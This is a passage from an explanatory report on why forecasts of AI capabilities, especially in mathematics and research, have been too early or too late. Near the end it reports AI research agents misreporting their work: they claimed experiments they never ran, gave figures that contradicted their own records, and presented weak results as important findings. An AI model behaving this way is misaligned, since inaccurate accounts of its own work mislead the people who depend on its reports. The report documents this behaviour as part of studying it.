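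As the models grew, the share of training runs that succeeded rose mostly gradually. But a series with only one model at each size could show either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the random starts. Zhao and colleagues found the same split between successful and failed runs when they partly reset a 500-million-parameter language model 80 times and trained it further on exam questions each time. A model three times as large learned the task every time.

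Even a forecaster who knew the trend perfectly could therefore not be certain of the date. Suppose a model of one size has a 30% chance of learning a skill and the next size up has a 60% chance. If a company trains one of each, there is a 30% chance that the skill appears in the smaller model, a 42% chance that it first appears in the larger one, and a 28% chance that neither learns it. Training the largest models many times to measure these chances would be far too expensive.

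Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when its performance on a task suddenly jumps. They used ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with copies of the models saved at many points in training. Every run at the two largest sizes learned one of the tasks, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. These runs learned it earlier on average than the smaller models did, but the timing was unpredictable. Performance jumped when attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier words to use in predicting the next one, learned to select the right ones. Copying these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump gave that version most of the ability.

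An internal change like this can give advance warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings and watched for an attention head that models need before they can copy patterns. The order in which the models formed this head almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977). The warning typically came about 15% of the training run ahead. But on an artificial language where the same head was useful for something else, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not learn the skill. Howe eliminated the false alarms by requiring a combination of internal signs. The method depends on knowing which parts of the network a skill needs, and nobody knows this for proving theorems.

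Accounts of the dispute still differ. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the jumps may well disappear under a smoother score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside the models. The second account better fits the experiments done since 2023.

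### Predicting task scores from smaller models

The best-known successful forecast of a model's ability on a task is for GPT-4, whose average prediction error OpenAI had also forecast accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The measure was the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. OpenAI fitted the formula

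−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, where C is the training computation and α and k are positive constants. It recorded the forecasts before GPT-4's training had finished.

The forecasts were accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method also requires every small model to solve each problem at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. It therefore works only for abilities that small models already have to some degree, and can't predict when a first success will occur.

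OpenAI also described an ability it found hard to predict. A task called Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a bet by the odds rather than by how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which make forecasting harder because researchers have to predict the probabilities a model will give the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The larger model has tripled the probability of the right answer, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

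In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much scoring methods weaken the relationship between training computation and performance, using five families of models and 12 benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the raw probability of the right answer was strongly correlated with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers calculated that probability among only the listed options, the share of questions with a strong correlation fell to 40%. Marking answers simply right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and using the Brier score didn't restore it. This corrects the 2023 mirage paper, which had the same first author and presented the Brier score as a way to make progress look smooth and predictable again.

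None of these methods applies when every existing model scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got some information even then by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model rises above chance at an earlier stage than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and training on more examples makes this happen earlier still. The researchers measured the effect for different numbers of examples, then extrapolated to estimate when a model without fine-tuning would start to succeed.

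They made the predictions using only models with 3 billion parameters, and checked them against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. The table shows how much more computation the first successful model needed than the largest model used for the earliest successful prediction. The last column converts this into time, assuming that developers quadruple their training computation every year.

| Benchmark | How far ahead, in computation | Advance notice |
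|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

On the same assumption, OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for GPT-4 would give about five years' notice, but only for problems that small models could already sometimes solve. The mathematics result is also a little uncertain, because one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

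Snell and colleagues then tried a harder programming benchmark, APPS, where the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 billion to 500 billion), but had no larger model of the same kind to test the prediction. They also warned that fine-tuning may help less on tasks that combine many different skills, which would include most research.

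### How often task scores follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how often scores improve predictably as models get better at predicting text. Scores followed a clean curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they jumped, fell, rose and fell again, varied too much to reveal a pattern, or showed no trend.

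Even a clean curve in one experiment may not appear in another. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The studies differed in the number of answer choices they gave the models, among other things. The 39% figure comes from one set of models and tasks, and it could be quite different for others.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, disputed the conclusion. Earlier forecasters usually predicted a model's error first, then converted it into a test score, so mistakes in the two stages added up. Krajewski's group at Apple predicted the score directly from training computation. On 12 benchmarks, their forecasts for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as the models they were based on were off by 2 percentage points on average. The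 largest miss was 5.6 points, on school mathematics.

Their success doesn't extend to the difficult case either, which is predicting an ability before it appears. They fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too erratic. They also kept the training data and the ratio of data to model size fixed, which reduces the kind of variation that Lourie's group had found between studies. The two results are compatible, because scores can be predictable within one carefully controlled series of models once the ability has appeared, and still be hard to predict across developers or before it appears.

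Research in 2026 has improved the methods but has not removed this limit. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores from the earlier scores of many models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a model's prediction error follows a regular law even at 4 million parameters, but only if they tried hundreds of training settings to find the best ones. They could see no law with only four or 16 settings per model size. Small errors still grew when the researchers extrapolated to larger models, and they accept that task abilities are often impossible to know in advance.

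Most of this work also concerns fairly easy tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested the earlier methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, which are closer to research than everyday reasoning or grammar are.

### Reinforcement learning on problems a computer can check

The forecasts so far assume that a model's ability depends on its size, its training text and the computation used in training. This was a reasonable simplification for about a decade. By February 2026, however, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that a growing share of the improvement came from methods that developers apply after the initial training, though larger training runs still helped.

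One of these methods is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against tests. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Developers can repeat this over huge numbers of problems without paying people to mark the attempts. Mathematics suits this method, as Go suited AlphaGo, because a computer can check reliably and with little computation whether an attempt succeeded.

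Forecasts based on model size didn't account for reinforcement learning, because they describe how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whether or not the reasoning resembles anything people have written. Two models of the same size, trained on the same text, can therefore differ greatly in mathematical ability if only one was also trained on problems whose answers were checked. The observed link between prediction error and ability holds only among models with the same initial training data. Snell and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might not apply to models trained differently.

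OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from its initial training. On multiple-choice questions, the model did equally well on average before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Forecasters in 2023 therefore had evidence that they could ignore later training, but this evidence was a poor guide to what a newer kind of training could do for mathematics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly rewards answers that people prefer, whereas the newer kind rewards correct answers.

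### Longer running time

The other change was to let models work for longer on each question. A model that writes out intermediate steps can break a problem into parts, compare approaches and detect its own mistakes. In the example of 100 steps, a model with a 10% chance of an error at each step has a 0.003% chance of getting the whole answer right. If it finds and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, the error rate falls to 1% per step and the chance of success rises to 37%. A forecast based on the model's size would have missed this improvement, because the size stayed the same.

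Wei and colleagues had already collected early signs of this in 2022. Writing out their reasoning helped models solve mathematical word problems only if they had been trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning models to write out their working helped those with as few as 40 million parameters add eight-digit numbers. Experiments on small models could therefore have suggested that written reasoning was useless for word problems, shortly before it became one of the main ways to improve models' performance on them.

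A developer can also spend running time on repeated attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that gets each step right with probability 95% solves a 100-step problem in only 0.6% of attempts. With 100 attempts, it has a 45% chance of at least one correct answer, and with 1,000 attempts the chance is more than 99%. The extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer from hundreds of wrong ones. A proof checker such as Lean can do that for mathematics, so a model with a very low success rate can still settle open problems.

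Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. GPT-6 Astra's repeated failures on most of the Erdős conjectures also suggest that some problems are beyond a model however often it tries. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how the chance of failing a single question shrinks exponentially with more attempts, while the average over a benchmark improves much more slowly because a group of very hard questions remains unsolved.

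Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts on HumanEval improved the pass rate faster for models trained with more computation. A forecaster who measured the benefit of extra attempts on a small model would therefore have underestimated it for a large one.

Bengio and colleagues report that letting models run for longer brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad used this approach. More time doesn't always help, because models sometimes produce long stretches of irrelevant or repetitive reasoning.

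Developers usually combine reinforcement learning with longer running time, because the training teaches a model to use that time better. It is therefore hard to tell how much each method contributed to the improvement in mathematics. Forecasters in 2022 who wanted to predict the olympiad gold from model size would have needed to foresee both methods, and that they would work especially well together on problems with checkable answers. Researchers can now fit curves to running time, as they do for size, but they could not do this until developers had shown that it was worth increasing.

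## Arguments about why the dates are missed

Reinforcement learning and longer running times help to explain why models improved so quickly at mathematics after 2022, but not why Simon and Newell's 1957 forecast was decades too early, or why the forecasts of researchers surveyed in 2016 were decades too late. There are at least six broader explanations. Each implies something about whether forecast dates will be too early or too late, and by roughly how much, so each can be tested against the record.

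### Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had a billion years to improve sight and movement but perhaps less than 100,000 to improve abstract thought. In his view, abstract thought seems hard only because people haven't mastered it yet.

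*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a more detailed version. The human genome contains about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain may hold 100 terabytes, so evolution could only improve how the brain is built and how it learns, not encode skills in it directly. It did this most for skills that are old and important for survival. These skills look easy because people differ little in them, while mathematical research looks hard because productivity in it may differ tenfold between people. Erdil infers that machines will take over a task sooner if the gap between the median person and the best people with equal training is larger.

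If forecasters judge a task by how hard it is for humans, their dates should therefore be too late for mathematics and too early for perception and movement. The recent record mostly fits this pattern. AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 25 years before the date in the 2016 survey, while robotics had fallen behind the same survey's forecasts by 2023. In December 2024 Erdil predicted the order in which tasks would be automated, without giving dates. He listed the abstract parts of mathematics and science among the next tasks, and he was right about mathematics within two years.

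Chess doesn't fit this explanation, which implies that forecasts for tasks people find hard should be too late. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was 30 years too early. Simon also hadn't entirely overlooked Moravec's point, since in 1960 he expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026, objects that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Across all 400, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for machines. But people seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. In the 200 tasks that remain, every task that is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice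 versa. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* similarly attributes the paradox to memorable cases, and expects little or no overall correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines.

Two recent experiments suggest the answer depends on which tasks one compares. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave 100 small puzzles of five types to people and to three AI models. They estimated difficulty from how long people took and how much reasoning the models wrote. Among puzzles of the same type, people and models largely agreed about which were harder, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. This was mainly because arithmetic puzzles were hardest for people and easiest for the models, while mazes were hardest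 for the models.

What is difficult for people and what is difficult for AI agents match more closely on longer computer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), 76.3% of the tasks that take a skilled person more than two hours were hard for agents, compared with 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour. The second figure is still high because agents struggle with things people do without thinking, such as closing a moving pop-up window.

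Human difficulty is a fair guide to which of several similar problems AI will solve first. At the 2025 olympiad, for example, both companies' systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which is usually among the hardest for people. But human difficulty is a poor guide to the order in which machines will master different kinds of tasks, such as proving theorems and folding laundry.

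### The first success is an extreme event

A forecast of when AI will first solve an open problem is about the best result among many attempts. The formula for repeated attempts at one problem also gives the chance of at least one success on N different problems, each with an independent chance q:

1 − (1 − q)^N

| Chance of solving each problem | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | At least one of 1,000 |
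|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

With 100 problems, raising q, the chance of solving each one, from 0.1% to 3% makes a first success go from unlikely to nearly certain, although the system still fails on 97% of the problems. An even chance of a first success requires a q of only 0.69%. A forecaster who thinks about a typical problem, and predicts the first success for when q reaches 50%, will give too late a date. If q doubles every six months, it takes about three years to rise from 0.69% to 50%.

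An error about ability matters more when q is growing slowly. Suppose a forecaster thinks q is a tenth of its real value. If q doubles every six months, the forecast date is 20 months too late. If q grows by 10% a year, the date is 24 years too late. The date can also be decades too late when progress is fast but the forecaster expects it to be slow.

Independence is a strong assumption here. If all 100 problems depend on the same breakthrough, which has a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one solution is 1% instead of 63%. Unequal difficulty raises the chance. For the same average chance per problem, a list with a few easy problems is more likely to yield a solution than one where all are equally hard.

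Unequal difficulty also implies that the earliest successes will usually be on minor problems, as they were in 2026. Google DeepMind's system settled only four of 700 Erdős problems in January, but at that rate the chance of at least one success across all 700 was 98%. Important results followed in May.

The argument doesn't explain the late dates for the Riemann hypothesis, since someone forecasting a single named problem has N = 1.

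This argument implies that a first success should come sooner than people expect, so it also can't explain why the 1957 prediction of a new theorem was too early. But people who take a first success as typical of a system's ability will expect reliable performance too soon. Simon and Newell may have made this mistake, since they were generalising from a handful of working programs.

### Effort and money respond to promise

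Forecasts that extrapolate from past progress usually assume that people will keep working on the problem about as hard as before. But researchers, money and computing power tend to move from problems with disappointing results to those with promising ones.

If progress is proportional to effort, a milestone that is ten years away at the present rate will arrive in 5.7 years if effort grows by 20% a year. If effort shrinks by 20% a year, the milestone will never arrive, because all future effort will add up to only about four and a half years' worth at the present rate. Forecasts made just before a boom should therefore be moderately too late, while those made just before a decline can be too early by any amount.

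Simon blamed his missed chess date on an increase in effort that never came, though he was defending his own forecast. In Go, Brundage argued that part of AlphaGo's lead came from resources that no earlier team had. Money now has a much larger effect, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

AI may also be adding to the effort. METR suspects this has happened at Anthropic, but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR measured a 1.9-fold speed-up in the company's progress on benchmarks, and at that pace a score that had been 19 months away would take ten months to reach.

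Future growth can also be slower than past growth. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will use up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, and it's unclear whether text written by AI can fully replace it.

This argument doesn't entirely excuse the forecasters, because investment is more visible than most causes of progress. Companies announce data centres years before they finish them, so a forecaster can estimate how much computing power is coming, even without knowing what it will make possible.

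### Abilities that come from general training have no project plan

An engineer can estimate when a bridge will open from the list of work still to do, but there is no such list for an ability that appears because a developer trained a general model on more data. Forecasts of such abilities should therefore have large errors in both directions. They should lean towards dates that are too late if people assume that a problem nobody is working on is far from a solution. That would have been a natural assumption about the Riemann hypothesis early in 2026.

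This describes language models around 2022 fairly well. It fits the rest of the record less well, because forecasters also misjudged abilities that people were deliberately building. AlphaGo and AlphaFold each had a dedicated team. The Logic Theorist and the early chess programs were also built for one purpose, and Simon and Newell knew the plan but were still wrong by 30 years. The later progress in mathematics wasn't purely a by-product either, since developers chose to train models on problems with checkable answers.

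Some developers now publish target dates, as OpenAI did for its research intern. These dates can be informative because the company controls how much it spends, but they are less informative when the company also judges whether it has met them.

### Outsiders see older models

Companies test their strongest models for months before releasing them. If progress is steady and outsiders see models that are six months old, their forecasts should be about six months too late. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, the model outsiders see has about a third of the time horizon of the one inside the company.

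The clearest example is the olympiad gold of July 2025, when traders were still lowering their estimates a few days before the announcement. The gap can account for errors of months, or perhaps a year or two if an unreleased model uses a new method, but not for the 25-year error on the Putnam. It also doesn't apply to the 1950s, because the people who made the boldest predictions then had written the programs themselves.

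Access to the newest systems also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools were from around early 2025, and newer ones may help more, but the trial is still a reason for caution about employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

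Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to measure how much of their own research is done by AI, and to record it in a standard form that they could later share. They think outsiders' estimates based on indirect signs would be far less reliable. However, a company may not want competitors or regulators to see the figures.

### Speakers have reasons to sound bold or cautious

A company seeking investors gains from predicting an early date, while an academic may avoid doing so for fear of looking naive. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* accuses AI leaders of promising that trillions of dollars of data centres will lead to a cure for cancer, without explaining how. Past exaggeration can also make other people more pessimistic. For example, Ken Thompson's story about overoptimistic chess forecasts probably lowered the Turing centenary audience's expectations for Go.

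If incentives were the main cause, executives' forecasts should be consistently too early and independent experts' too late. The executives' record is mixed. Musk was too early, but Hassabis was close. The 2022 tournament is stronger evidence against this explanation. Superforecasters there had no product to sell and could earn bonuses for accuracy, but they still thought an olympiad gold was very unlikely.

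Incentives can also explain any error after the fact, because a commentator can usually find a reason why a speaker might have wanted to sound bold or cautious. The explanation is useful only if someone identifies the incentive beforehand and adjusts the forecast for it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, but independent forecasters are less likely to know about unreleased models.

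### Early optimism and later pessimism

| Explanation | Early dates, such as those of 1957 | Late dates, such as those of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty misleads | Language and vision, but not chess | Mathematics |
| First success is extreme | Only if people generalised from a demonstration | "Any open problem", but not a named one |
| Effort responds to promise | Yes, if effort falls short | Yes, if effort grows |
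| No project plan | No | Partly |
| Outsiders see older models | No | Only errors of months or a few years |
| Speakers' incentives | Possibly | Possibly, but not in paid tournaments |

Only the argument about effort accounts for both kinds of error without extra assumptions, but it leaves much of the 1957 chess error unexplained. Simon and Newell expected selective search to win, and more effort on it might not have produced a champion by 1967.

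The length of the forecasts, rather than psychology or economics, may explain part of the change from dates that were too early to dates that were too late. Simon and Newell looked ten years ahead. A ten-year forecast can be too late by at most ten years but too early by any amount, so an error of decades could only mean that the date was too early. The 2016 respondents gave dates as late as 2059, and until such a date passes, the only error anyone can detect is that it was too late.

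Unbiased but very uncertain forecasters could therefore have left a similar record. The misses on mathematics still matter, because several fell outside the forecasters' own ranges, and shorter-term forecasts, such as those for the olympiad, were also too pessimistic.

### Whether forecasters could have known

Some of the surprises were foreseeable from public data. Go ratings pointed to about 2017, and extending a line through the protein scores of 2016 and 2018 gave a date only a year late. Sarma and colleagues think several inputs to forecasts contain real information, including scaling laws, investment levels and trends in computing power.

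Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating from current abilities isn't enough to forecast AI progress. A forecaster can also consider how much training data exists for a task and how difficult it is to tell a model whether it has succeeded. This reasoning favoured mathematics, and AlphaGo's win had made it possible by 2016, but that year's survey respondents still expected AI to take decades to produce publishable theorems.

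But it is easier to predict the order of tasks with this kind of reasoning than to predict a date, and forecasters can only extend a trend in something that has been measured. They could not have used any public data to arrive at November 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis. Hindsight also makes it easy to pick the right trend. Greenblatt had reasons to expect a jump in time horizons in 2025, and if it had happened, people would now be calling it foreseeable too.

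### Whether wide intervals are good enough

A different defence is that forecasters should give wide ranges and that these are useful. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. Sarma and colleagues compare forecasts to the scenarios defence planners use. A planner doesn't need to know the exact probability of a crisis to prepare for it, as long as it is plausible and would have serious effects.

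They also recommend deciding in advance which events should lead to a change of plan. Their examples are an AI system completing weeks-long software projects on its own, and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. People can then watch for these events instead of relying on a date that is hard to predict. But the warning may come late, and someone still has to judge whether the event has happened.

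The defence is sound for ranges that are wide enough, but many published ranges were too narrow, including I. J. Good's and the 2016 survey's range for the Putnam. Wider ranges would have been more honest, though a range must exclude some dates to be useful. A forecast of "some time between 2020 and 2120" would almost never be wrong, but it would help few people plan.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* goes further and says that people needn't predict breakthroughs, because society takes a long time to adopt them. Factories took 40 years to replace steam with electricity, and Waymo was testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. This advice is reasonable for driverless cars but works less well for mathematics, where the proof itself is the product. OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in one day, and mathematicians working on those problems had no adoption period in which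 to change their plans.

### Checkable problems and open-ended research

The results in mathematics may also be a poor guide to research in general. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. If they are right, forecasts of automated research based on proofs and benchmark scores will be too early, unlike recent forecasts, which have been too late.

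The proposed cause is the training method. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and Newsroom America notes that this signal is hard to get when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A system can play millions of games of chess and learn from every result, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out right away which were good.

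In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

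The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' ideas were close to those of the human authors, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

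Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults. The models were also a generation behind those of November.

Three exercises from the autumn give a more mixed picture:

- Xuan (2026), in *REE*, describes 100 research problems where an agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working solution, and a numerical score measures the improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%.
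- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain.
- Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, reports on nine agents that each wrote 15 follow-up papers on unpublished research directions from scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions. In 114 of them there was a problem of honesty, most often a claim to have done work that the agent had never done or figures that contradicted its own records.

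The first and third results fit Kapoor and colleagues' explanation, but the second complicates it. Agents could check their progress, because a training technique has a measurable effect, and they still did badly. In Xuan's exercise the best solutions mostly adapted or combined established methods, which suggests that tasks are harder for AI when they need a new idea, as well as when they lack a score. Yet AI did find new ideas in mathematics in 2026. One possible reason is that a computer can check many steps of a proof with the computation needed for one experiment in training a model.

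It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Finding out would take repeated measurements of the same open-ended tasks, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to make. Naam's comparison of OpenAI's internal tasks with trend lines suggests it is growing. But *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) mentions analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

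Hall and Myers's own test assesses study design and choice of question separately, while the other exercises combine them. They compared the newest models' proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing a good study takes judgement and has no automatic score, so models can evidently improve at some open-ended work. AI may therefore be able to design good studies long before it can decide what is worth studying.
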